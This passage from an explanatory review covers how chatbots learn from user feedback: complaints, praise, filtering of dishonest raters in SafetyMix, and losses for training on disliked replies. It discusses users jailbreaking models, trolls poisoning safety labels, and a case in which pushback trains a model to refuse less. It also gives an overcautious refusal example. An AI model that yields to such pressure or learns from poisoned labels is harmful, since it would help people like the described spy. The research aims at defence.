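Praise is a risky signal because a system that reinforces whatever users praise would also reinforce unsafe answers. In both collections, the messages leading up to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When Liu and colleagues read examples, they found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or talk it out of its safety rules.

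Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the models in the logs, write new answers to requests that had drawn a complaint, sometimes showing it the complaint and sometimes not. They fine-tuned smaller models on the answers and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the results. These are the scores for one model, Vicuna-7B, with data from WildChat:

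| Fine-tuned on | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| nothing further | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| new answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| new answers to requests that drew a complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| answers revised in light of the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint helped the model on the short questions but made it worse on the hard ones than it was with no extra training. A second model, Mistral-7B, also lost much of its WildBench gain when the answers took account of complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely.

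Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend think the scoring is partly to blame. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them with and without feedback. In one example, they deleted the condition from a database command so that it would erase every user. A small model fixed 77.9% of the planted errors with feedback and 42.7% without, while a larger one fixed 95.6% and 86.3%. On real complaints, feedback raised the fix rate from 26% to 53% for the small model and from 70% to 89% for the large one. But a strong language model judging the answers often failed to prefer the ones that fixed the complaint. When only the answer written with feedback had done so, the judge preferred it just 54% of the time for the small model and 34% for the large one.

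This is good evidence that automatic judges undervalue corrections they couldn't have made themselves. It does not overturn the WildBench result, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how well models revise answers and did not train any model on the revisions. Their figures for real complaints are also unreliable, because the judge that decided whether an answer had fixed the problem agreed with human checkers only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). For the planted errors, kappa was 0.81. In real conversations, "fixed" also means that the new answer did what the user asked, which is not always an improvement.

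They also found that only 48% of real complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe was not wrong. A chatbot trained on that complaint would give vegan recipes to people who hadn't asked for them.

### Learning one user's preferences

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, tried to separate personal preferences from general ones. They used GPT-4o to sort the messages in WildChat and found that 26.5% retried an earlier request and included some feedback, while only 1.25% were praise. A model then summarised each person's past conversations into a "persona", such as someone who likes statistics and short answers.

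When a user complained, the model rewrote its original reply to address the complaint. The researchers then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original, given that user's persona. For requests without a follow-up, the model wrote 64 candidate replies. A reward model, also given the persona, scored them, and the researchers used the highest- and lowest-scoring replies as a training pair.

They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and had OpenAI's o3 compare its replies with ChatGPT's originals. Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons before training and 52.0% after training on rewrites. A version that rewrote its answers without seeing the complaints reached 46.3%, so much of the gain did not depend on the complaints. In a small study, ten people preferred the trained models to the original Llama about 73% of the time.

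The method depended on a filter. To guard against harmful follow-ups, Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original. They also removed other low-quality examples. Without the filtering, the gains shrank from 23.4 to 2.5 points on one set of tests and from 17.7 to 3.3 on the other. Unfiltered complaints were therefore of little use as training data, though the result does not show how many were harmful rather than merely confused. The tests covered personalisation, instruction-following and reasoning, but not safety.

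### Using the model's own second thoughts

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispense with the reward model. Their method relies on the fact that a language model can often correct itself once it has seen the user's reaction. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that he wanted only yes or no. The researchers put that objection into the prompt and recompute how probable the model finds each token of its original reply. For token $y_i$ the training signal is

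$$A_i = \ln \frac{p(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

where $x$ is the conversation before the reply, $y_{<i}$ is the reply up to that token, and $o$ is the user's next message. If the objection cuts the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.06, the signal is $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.3$, and training makes the comma less likely next time. Tokens that become more probable in hindsight get a positive signal.

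Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on 14,000 WildChat conversations. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to those of a reference model. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on the same test, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on a set of hard maths and coding problems.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the method makes the model serve whatever the user in the conversation wants. That is the right goal when the user wants a shorter answer, but the method has no separate step for checking whether the user should get what he wants.

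### When users thank a system for failing

A user's thanks can mislead a system even when no user is hostile. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated shopping assistants that trained every night on the day's attempts. In some runs, a separate model selected the attempts to learn from, using only the simulated customer's request and reaction. An early version of this model rated "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. The next version still counted customers politely giving up as success, and three of the five assistants that relied on it collapsed after the first night's training.

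Kongsilp then built a version that first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict, and learned nothing from vague reactions. For two weeks, four of five assistants performed close to the level of assistants trained on the true outcomes. Their performance later declined, apparently because the check left so few lessons, and by day 60 they did no better than assistants that judged their own work.

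In another experiment, simulated customers could not see whether the assistant had done what they asked. The model read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected were failures for which customers had sincerely thanked the assistant. The experiment used very small language models and no real people, so the percentages may not carry over to a real service. The problem would, because better reading of reactions can't reveal what the user never knew, as with the man who thanked the bot for telling him to reheat his rice.

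### "No, tell me properly"

Suppose two users each ask an assistant, "How do I get into a phone without the passcode?" The assistant tells both that it can't help, and both reply, "no, tell me properly". The first user has already explained that she changed the passcode on her own phone last night and forgot it. Refusing her was unhelpful, since she could erase the phone and restore it from a backup. The second has said that he wants to read his girlfriend's messages while she is asleep. Refusing him was correct, although he is just as annoyed.

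A system that used only the last exchange could not distinguish the two conversations. The self-feeding chatbot would probably detect dissatisfaction in both and ask the man what it should have said. Liu and colleagues' categories would class both messages as complaints. "No, tell me properly" has four words, so in both conversations the refusal passes Pang and colleagues' "any response" rule and fails every other rule they tested.

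More elaborate methods can go wrong too. With the method of Jin and colleagues, the man's demand could produce a rewrite that explains how to get into his girlfriend's phone, and the filter would stop it only if the reward model scored the refusal higher. With the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether the demand makes the model less likely to refuse. If we treat the refusal as a single token for simplicity, and seeing the demand lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the signal is $\ln(0.6/0.9) \approx -0.41$. The model then becomes less likely to refuse the next person who asks, even before that person pushes back.

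The user's next reaction doesn't show whether the refusal was right. If the assistant gives in and the man writes "great, thanks", his log contains a complaint followed by a satisfied reply, just as the woman's would. The earlier messages are better evidence because they show what each person wanted. A reviewer who has not seen the user's reaction could also judge the refusal against a written policy.

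Some users will lie about their purpose, so the reviewer should consider what answer would replace the refusal. Instructions for erasing a phone solve the woman's problem and are of little use to someone who wants to read its contents, so the assistant could give them to either user, and training it to do so would be an improvement. The developer should not train on an answer that explains how to bypass the passcode and keep the messages, however the user reacted, because those instructions would help the man spy.

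Checking all this takes work, but there may be little of it to do, because Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies in both collections. Refusals were also about as common before praise as before complaints. A developer with similar logs could set aside every message that follows a refusal, have people review a sample, and discard the unclear cases. However, the model would then learn more slowly from people like the woman, whose complaints are the best evidence that it refuses too much.

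## How can a system tell honest raters from hostile ones?

A developer trying to find a dishonest minority among its users needs something to compare each person's labels with and a rule for how much disagreement to tolerate. Meta's researchers compared several such rules in 2022, around the time they launched BlenderBot 3.

### A benchmark with known trolls

Researchers can't look up which members of the public lied, so *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses simulated trolls whose false labels are known. In its benchmark, SafetyMix, a classifier must learn to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using labels from both honest and dishonest users.

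The messages come from a 2019 study by Dinan and colleagues. Crowdworkers wrote 30,000 of them, and one in ten is unsafe. Half are standard messages, and the rest are adversarial, meaning the researchers asked for messages that would be difficult for a classifier. The study's web page, *dialogue safety*, calls the strategy "build it, break it, fix it", because people attacked a classifier and the researchers then made it more robust to such attacks.

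SafetyMix deals these messages out to one type of helper and six types of troll:

| User | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | standard | correct |
| Troll | standard | 80% reversed |
| Master troll | adversarial | 80% reversed |
| Lazy troll | standard | 80% noisy |
| Safe troll | standard and adversarial | always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | standard and adversarial | always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight troll | adversarial, unsafe only | always "safe" |

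In the main tests, half the users were helpers and half were trolls. Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten from each of roughly twenty users.

A troll who labels every message unsafe is much easier to spot than one who labels every message safe. If one in ten of the messages a user labels is unsafe, as in the overall pool, the first troll is wrong 90% of the time and can be identified within a few labels. The second is right 90% of the time without reading anything. A filter that counts errors could mistake him for a slightly careless helper, even though he mislabels all the unsafe messages, which a safety classifier most needs to learn from.

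Feedback in SafetyMix is simpler than in a public chat because users label messages as safe or unsafe. BlenderBot 3's users instead said whether they liked the bot's replies, which is partly a matter of taste.

### Checking one label at a time

An example-based filter needs a way to check each label, and the cheapest is to compare it with the prediction of another classifier, called a reference model. But the developer has only the suspect data to train the reference model on, and a model trained on a false label may simply reproduce it.

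Ju and colleagues avoided this problem with cross-validation. They split the training data into three parts and trained three classifiers, each on two of the parts. Each classifier then predicted labels for the part it had not seen. Where the prediction disagreed with the user's label, "per-example flip" reversed the label and "per-example removal" discarded the message.

Removing disputed labels is safer than reversing them. With only two possible labels, reversing every disputed one has the same effect as replacing all the users' labels with the reference model's predictions, so the final classifier is trained on all of that model's mistakes.

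Soft bootstrapping, which Reed and colleagues proposed in 2014, keeps every message but trusts its label less. Ordinary training compares the model's prediction with the label alone. Soft bootstrapping compares it with a blend of the label and the model's own current prediction:

$$L = -\sum_k \big[\beta t_k + (1-\beta) q_k\big] \ln q_k$$

Here $t_k$ is 1 for the label the user gave and 0 for the other, $q_k$ is the probability that the model gives to label $k$, and $\beta$ is the weight on the user's label. If a user marks a message safe, the model gives "safe" a probability of only 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.8, then the training target for "safe" is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ instead of 1, so a label to which the model gives a low probability affects training a little less.

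The project page's recipe also cleans the validation set, the data a developer holds back to decide when to stop training. Without this step, trolls would influence which version of the model is judged best.

### Checking the whole user

Shuster and colleagues found that people who sent BlenderBot 3 one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another, which suggests that abuse comes from repeat offenders. But people who send abusive messages don't necessarily give false labels, and complaints about nonsense were no less accurate in adversarial conversations. A system should therefore filter users by the accuracy of their labels rather than the rudeness of their messages.

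Ju and colleagues used the same cross-validated predictions as before, but grouped them by user. "Per-user removal" gives each user a trustworthiness score and discards everything from users who score badly. "Per-user plus example removal" also discards individual disputed labels from the remaining users.

A gentler method, soft PURR (for "per-user robust removal"), scores each example partly on its own merits and partly on the user's record. As Shuster and colleagues describe it, the score for example $i$ is

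$$T_i = s_i + \alpha \sum_{j \ne i} s_j,$$

where $s_i$ is the trustworthiness of that example, the sum covers the same user's other examples, and $\alpha$ sets how much the record counts. The SafetyMix paper is inconsistent about this formula. It remarks that setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the per-example method, which is true of the version above but not of the formula it prints. The BlenderBot 3 report's wording fits the remark, so it is probably the intended method.

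A user's record can change which label the filter discards first. Let $s$ be the probability that the reference model gives to a user's label. Suppose a helper has an unusual but correct label with $s = 0.3$, and nine others that average 0.8. A troll has a label that happens to look plausible, with $s = 0.7$, and nine others that average 0.3. Without their records, the filter would discard the helper's label first. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the helper's total is $0.3 + 0.1 \times 7.2 = 1.02$ and the troll's is $0.7 + 0.1 \times 2.7 = 0.97$, so the filter would discard the troll's label first.

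Because this formula adds scores instead of averaging them, someone with hundreds of messages could outscore an honest newcomer just by having more messages. This matters little in SafetyMix, where everyone has about ten messages, but it would matter a lot on a public website, where an average would work better.

### Why ten labels are better than one

Suppose a reference model misclassifies 20% of messages, and its mistakes are independent of one another and of who sent the message. It then disagrees with 20% of a helper's labels, and an example-based filter discards all of those labels. A troll who reverses 80% of his labels disagrees with the model whenever exactly one of the two is wrong, which has probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$.

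Now let each user give ten labels, and remove anyone with more than five disagreements. If $p$ is the chance of disagreement on one label, the chance of removal is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}.$$

The chance of at least six disagreements in ten ratings is about 0.6% for helpers, with $p = 0.2$, and about 81% for trolls, with $p = 0.68$. One disagreement is weak evidence about a person, but six out of ten are very unlikely to come from a helper.

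The next table shows how the rules perform on ten helpers and ten trolls, who together supply 200 labels, 80 of them wrong. Precision is the share of removed labels that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that the filter removed.

| Filter removes | Labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 200 | 80 (40%) | – | – |
| each disputed label | 112 | 16 (14%) | 73% | 80% |
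| users with more than five disputed labels | 118 | 13 (11%) | 82% | 84% |
| both | 90 | 5 (6%) | 68% | 94% |

Removing users discards fewer than one of the helpers' 100 labels on average, while removing disputed labels discards 20. Using both rules leaves the cleanest data but also discards a fifth of the helpers' labels. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much data the developer can spare.

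The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the model's mistakes are independent, but real classifiers make mistakes in clusters. Suppose the model misjudges 60% of messages in one dialect, which was rare in its training data, and only 10% of other messages. If a fifth of helpers write in that dialect, the model's overall error rate is still $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 20\%$. But the same rule now removes 63% of the helpers who write in the dialect and almost none of the others. In total, it removes 12.7% of all helpers, twenty times as many as before.

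Collecting more labels per person would make this problem worse. A longer record helps the filter identify honest users when mistakes are independent, but if the model is wrong about most of what an honest user says, more labels increase the filter's confidence that she is a troll.

### How well the filters worked

Shuster and colleagues summarise the main results. The figures are the percentage of test messages that the final classifier got wrong:

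| Method | Helpers only | Half trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no filter | 4% | 31% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4% | 24% |
| Per-example flip | 6% | 23% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% |
| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% |
| Per-user plus example removal | 5% | 12% |
| Perfect removal of trolls | 4% | 8% |

Even perfect filtering doesn't bring the error back to 4%, presumably because it removes half the training data. It lowers the error by 23 points compared with no filtering, and the best filter achieves 19 of those points. When all raters are honest, none of the filters adds more than two points to the error.

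The two methods that did well in the table use both the user's record and the individual label. Per-user removal alone did no better than flipping labels and worse than removing individual labels. These results support a narrower claim than Shuster and colleagues' conclusion that user-based methods work best.

Per-user removal also did worse than predicted by the calculation above. One likely reason is that the calculation assumes a more accurate reference model than can be trained on the benchmark. Each reference model trains on about 133 messages, many of them mislabelled, and even standard training on all 200 gives an error rate of 31%. If the reference model erred that often, even if its errors were independent, the rule of more than five disagreements would remove 5.5% of helpers and catch only 67% of trolls.

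The small training sets probably also make filtering look more necessary than it is. When half the users reverse 80% of their labels at random, 60% of all the labels are still correct, so with enough data a classifier could learn the right answers without any filter. This would not work if the trolls all lied about the same kind of message.

Ju and colleagues also tried the methods on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's deployment and report that user-based methods again detected bad data better. This result is encouraging but preliminary because the sample is small. Crowdworkers had judged about three in ten of the early users' messages to be bad. If the same share of these 527 messages were bad, each method's recall was measured on about 160 examples and has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Shuster and colleagues nevertheless planned to filter future training data this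 way.

### Why every filter failed against gaslight trolls

None of the filters beat standard training against gaslight trolls, who send only unsafe adversarial messages and label them all safe. Because helpers in SafetyMix send only standard messages, the only labels for subtle abuse are the false ones from these trolls.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 messages from helpers and 100 from gaslight trolls. If the helpers' messages keep the usual proportion, about ten are unsafe, and most of those are probably obvious. The reference models are then trained on dozens of subtly abusive messages marked safe and hardly any marked unsafe, so they learn to classify subtle abuse as safe. Their predictions on messages outside their training data then match the trolls' labels, which makes the trolls look like excellent raters.

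The filter can even make things worse. Only about ten of the 200 labels are "unsafe", so a model trained on this data will tend to predict "safe" for anything doubtful. Its predictions may then conflict with the helpers' few correct warnings, causing the filter to remove them.

No way of pooling these scores can solve the problem, because the information is not in the data. Someone outside the group has to label some subtle messages. A developer could pay crowdworkers for a few hundred such labels and train the reference model on them, or at least check that it classifies them correctly before using it to judge users. On a real website, some helpers would also run into subtle abuse and label it correctly, so the trolls would rarely supply all the labels in a category. But they might supply nearly all of them in a rare category, such as insults that only one community recognises.

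### Estimating how reliable each rater is

The standard method for handling unreliable observers comes from medicine, where several people record a patient's condition and nobody knows the true answer. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without that answer.

Their model gives every rater a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true answer that lists the probability of the rater giving each label. The matrix describes bias as well as accuracy. A safe troll, who labels every message "safe", would have a probability of 1 for "safe" in every row.

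If the matrices were known, working out the likely true label would be easy. The probability that the true label of item $i$ is $t$, given everyone's labels for it, is

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}},$$

where $\pi_t$ is how common label $t$ is overall, $y_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ gave to item $i$, and $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the entry in that rater's matrix for giving label $k$ when $t$ is true. Suppose that safe and unsafe are equally common. Ann, who is right 90% of the time, calls a message safe, while Bob and Carl, who are each right 60% of the time, call it unsafe. The weight for "safe" is $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.072$, and for "unsafe" it is $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.018$. The message is safe with a probability of 80%, although the majority said otherwise.

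The matrices are not known, so the method estimates them and the true labels in turn, a procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM). It starts with a guess at the true labels, usually the majority vote, and estimates each rater's matrix by counting how often the rater gave each label for each guessed true label. It then uses the matrices to revise the guesses with the formula above, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

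Dawid and Skene's method can use labels from a troll whom a filter would discard. If someone reliably reverses 80% of his labels, his "safe" is good evidence that a message is unsafe, and the method counts it as such. But the model fits the data equally well if all the true labels are reversed and the liars and honest raters swap roles. The starting guess determines which of these two solutions the method reaches, so most labels need to be right at the outset.

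### When only one person rates each reply

Dawid and Skene's model estimates each rater's reliability from items that several people have judged. Live feedback rarely includes such items, because each user has a private conversation and rates replies that nobody else sees. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) explains that when each item has only one label, that label is also the majority vote, so every rater agrees with the supposed truth and the method scores them all as perfect.

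Khetan and colleagues proposed using a classifier's predictions in place of the missing raters. Their method trains the classifier on the raw labels, estimates each rater's confusion matrix from how often the rater disagrees with it, then retrains it with less weight on doubtful labels. A label from someone who answers at random counts equally for every possible answer, so the classifier learns nothing from it. They tested the method on two photograph collections, ImageNet with simulated raters and MS-COCO with real ones. They found that when raters are good enough, spending a fixed budget on one label each for many items works better than buying several labels each for fewer items.

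SafetyMix's user-based filters follow much the same reasoning but check labels differently. Khetan and colleagues compare labels with the predictions of a model trained on those same labels, and rely on the model fitting correct labels better than wrong ones. A large model that memorises its training data would fit both. Ju and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each label only with predictions from models that were not trained on it.

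Both approaches need enough labels from each person, which are hard to get from live feedback. Most of BlenderBot 3's users rated nothing, and few conversations contained more than a handful of ratings. If a reference model errs 20% of the time, it has a 10% chance of disagreeing with an honest user on at least two of three ratings. A developer who removed people after two disagreements would lose many helpers, while waiting for ten ratings would leave most users unassessed.

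### Noisy preferences in language models

Developers of language models now often ask people which of two replies is better, instead of asking whether one reply is good. Researchers have adapted the idea of a reliability score to such comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give each rater a number $\beta$. In the usual form, the rater prefers reply A to reply B with probability

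$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the replies' true merits. If A is better by one unit, a rater with $\beta = 2$ picks it 88% of the time and one with $\beta = 0$ picks at random. One with $\beta = -2$ picks it only 12% of the time, as a troll would.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, built Dawid and Skene's model into language model training to estimate which reply was probably better in each comparison and how reliable each rater was. They discarded probable ties and gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed. At their chosen setting, a unanimous verdict gets a weight of 0.88, and a three-to-two vote among equally reliable raters gets 0.51.

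The researchers tested this on 10,461 comparisons by 227 paid raters. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, the model won 46.6% of comparisons against an older GPT-4 with the new method, up from 43.7% with ordinary training. Without the estimates of reliability, it won only 42.5%, so those estimates seem to account for the gain. The method did not help a different starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

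A second dataset had no record of who gave each label. Huang and colleagues treated the first label in every list as one rater's work, the second as another's, and so on. Scores mostly rose here too, but the "first rater" may be many different people, so we can learn little from this about finding unreliable people.

The reliability estimates were also poor for raters who had given few labels. The lowest scores on the first dataset, below 0.4, belonged mainly to these raters, and Huang and colleagues attribute the scores to a lack of data rather than bad work. A service that banned its lowest-scoring raters would therefore mostly remove its least active ones. The raters in these datasets were paid annotators, who leave much longer records than members of the public.

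Other methods make training less sensitive to wrong labels without identifying who gave them. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) lists filtering, label smoothing (replacing a target of 1 with something like 0.9), and loss functions that limit the effect of any one bad label. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes such a loss, which treats some comparisons as more likely to be reversed than others. These methods suit live feedback because they work even when each user gives only one rating, but they don't use a person's record of past errors. *How Humans Help LLMs* favours better monitoring and incentives for annotators, which is sensible for paid work but hard to apply to unpaid users.

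### Honest people who disagree

Every method so far treats disagreement as error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which comes from inattention or unclear instructions, from disagreement that is inherent in the task. For example, there is no single right answer to whether a joke about religion is offensive. A filter that compares raters with the majority, or with a model that learned from the majority, can't tell a saboteur from someone who sincerely finds the joke hurtful.

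Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, measured how often filters make this mistake. They used two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified bad raters by checks that went beyond the labels. One, DICES-350, contains safety ratings of 350 items by 123 people, 19 of them classed as spammers. The other, a survey of 207 crowdworkers about their own experiences, includes 40 classed as spammers. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters with three common methods and removed the lowest scorers first. One method, MACE, is a descendant of Dawid and Skene's model and assumes that each rater either gives the true answer or answers from a personal habit.

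On the safety ratings, MACE and a simple measure of agreement identified spammers slightly better than a baseline of removing nobody, and did best when they removed only the lowest 2–4% of raters. On the survey, no method beat that baseline. As the filters removed more people, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine raters, because the filters were discarding people with unusual opinions. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters, although spammers made up 15% of the raters in one dataset and 19% in the other.

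The filters failed partly because they expect spammers to be erratic. Most of the real spammers were indistinguishable from other raters, and those who did stand out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. In the safety ratings, someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with the others quite often, as SafetyMix's safe troll would, and so scores better than a thoughtful person with minority views, who agrees less often. The evidence comes from only two datasets, and the earlier researchers may have misclassified some people as spammers. The result is still a strong warning for safety labels, because DICES-350 is the kind of data that developers would want to clean.

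*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE by giving each subgroup of raters its own true label for every item, instead of assuming one true label for everyone. It evaluates raters against their own group. In simulations with 150 raters, 80% belonged to a majority group and 20% to a minority. As the groups disagreed about more items, the older models, including Dawid and Skene's, became steadily worse at recovering the minority's view. NUTMEG recovered most of it, with little loss of accuracy for the majority. Its estimates of how conscientious each rater was had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

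NUTMEG requires data on which group each rater belongs to. Chat services usually don't have this data, and many users would not want to provide it. Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could infer groups from how people label, which avoids asking users but makes it harder to say what a group has in common. Coordinated false feedback is a particular danger here, because the people giving it can look like a sincere minority.

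The choice of filter can change which prompts a model learns to treat as dangerous, even when the filtering looks like routine cleaning. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from preference data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many of the removed answers were not real preferences, because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. That may be right, and inconsistency is a fairer test than disagreement, because someone with unusual views can still be consistent. But the flipped verdicts do not prove that the new ones are better.

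A developer has to choose whose judgement the labels should represent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists several candidates, including the average user, a particular subgroup, the individual, or a compromise that every group could tolerate. The developer can't use statistics to choose between them. A company might reasonably let individuals decide how blunt a chatbot is with them, but use one written standard for advice about poisons.

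The filters remain useful if the developer treats a low score as a reason to look more closely. Fleisig and colleagues suggest also using evidence such as how long people spend on a task and how they answer questions with a known answer. A chat service could also send a sample of the suspect labels to crowdworkers before deleting any. In the dialect example, reviewers who spoke the dialect would see that the users were right and the classifier was wrong. Those users' labels would be the ones the classifier most needed to train on. Reviewers who did not speak the dialect might side with the classifier.

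## How is a model trained on replies it should not repeat?

After filtering its ratings, a developer still needs a way to train a model on the replies that users disliked, which ordinary fine-tuning does not provide. When the man with the overnight rice gave a thumbs down to "Sure, just reheat it until it's steaming", his rating marked the whole reply as bad without identifying the dangerous part or supplying the missing warning.

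Ordinary training minimises $-\ln p$, so one idea is to minimise $+\ln p$ for bad replies. But this quantity has no lower limit. Lowering a token's probability from 1% to 0.01% reduces it by 4.6, as much as lowering it from 100% to 1%. Training would keep pushing down tokens that the model had already stopped using, and could badly damage the rest of its language. Researchers have tried several solutions, which differ mainly in what replaces the bad reply.

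### Choosing among several drafts

Reranking uses a reward model to pick the best of several drafts and does not change the language model. Bad examples are as useful as good ones for training the reward model, because it has to learn the difference between them.

*DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) points out that reranking helps only if one of the drafts is good. If one draft in 50 warns about the rice, and the chatbot writes 20 independent drafts, the chance that at least one contains the warning is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about a third. In practice the chance may be lower, since drafts of the same answer tend to be similar. The developer can also fine-tune the chatbot on its own highest-scoring drafts to improve future drafts, but this too depends on the chatbot sometimes getting the answer right.

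### Lowering the probability of bad words

Unlikelihood training changes the model itself. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, devised it to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences it wrote were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. For each unwanted token they added the loss

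$$L = -\ln(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to that token. The loss is about 2.3 when $p$ is 0.9 and about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.1. It reaches zero when $p$ does, so the pressure fades as the token becomes rare.

Welleck and colleagues penalised words that had already appeared in the text, which required no human labels. A developer with ratings can instead penalise the tokens of disliked replies and train on liked replies in the ordinary way. This penalises every token of a disliked reply, including harmless ones such as "it". Over many examples, training on liked replies that also contain "it" partly offsets the penalty.

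Probabilities must add up to 1, so whatever the bad token loses has to go to other tokens. A language model computes a score $s_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities with

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Unlikelihood training lowers the bad token's score and raises the scores of all other tokens, with larger increases for those that were already more likely. If it makes "Sure" a less likely start to the answer about rice, the probability of "Yes" can rise as easily as that of "No".

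### Steering each word with a second set of scores

Director, the system that Arora and colleagues built, checks the reply while the model is writing it. A language model ends in a "head", a layer that turns its internal representation of the text so far into a score for each possible next token. Director adds a second head, which estimates for each token the probability that the text will still be acceptable if that token comes next. The two heads share the rest of the network. Ordinary text trains the language head, labelled good and bad replies train the classifier head, and the total loss is

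$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \gamma L_{\text{class}},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much the classification counts. To write a reply, the system multiplies the two estimates:

$$P(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\, P_{\text{class}}(x_t)^{\gamma}.$$

$Z$ makes the results add up to 1, and the developer can change $\gamma$ after training, with $\gamma = 0$ switching the classifier off.

Suppose the language head gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 as the first word of the answer about rice, "No" 0.3 and "Well" 0.1. If the classifier head has learned enough from ratings to score them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6, multiplying each probability by its score, with $\gamma = 1$, gives 0.06, 0.27 and 0.06. Dividing these by their sum gives "No" a probability of 69% and "Sure" 15%. Unlike reranking, this method can produce an answer that the language head alone would rarely generate.

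Earlier systems used a separate classifier to guide each word, which was slow. In tests by Arora and colleagues, two of these systems, FUDGE and PACER, took 2.0 and 3.7 seconds per reply, compared with 0.32 seconds for Director and 0.23 for an ordinary model.

The tests used toxic comments from Wikipedia as prompts, because models trained on internet conversations tend to answer abuse with abuse. An independent safety classifier classified 60.7% of the ordinary model's replies as safe, 74.6% with reranking and 90.3% with Director. People judged fewer replies safe, 54 of 150 from the ordinary model (36%) and 107 of 150 from Director (71%). The improvement was about as large in people's ratings as in the classifier's, but the classifier overstated the safety of both systems by roughly 20 percentage points.

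### The CRINGE loss

Director needs an altered network, so it is awkward to apply to an existing model. *The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that changes only the loss. Meta later used this method, CRINGE ("contrastive iterative negative generation"), to train BlenderBot 3x on deployment data.

For each token of a bad reply, the method looks up the model's other most likely tokens at that point (the researchers used the top five) and picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. It then treats this token as the right answer and the bad token as the wrong one. If their scores are $s^+$ and $s^-$, the loss is

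$$L_{\text{CR}} = -\ln \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + e^{s^-}} = \ln\left(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\right).$$

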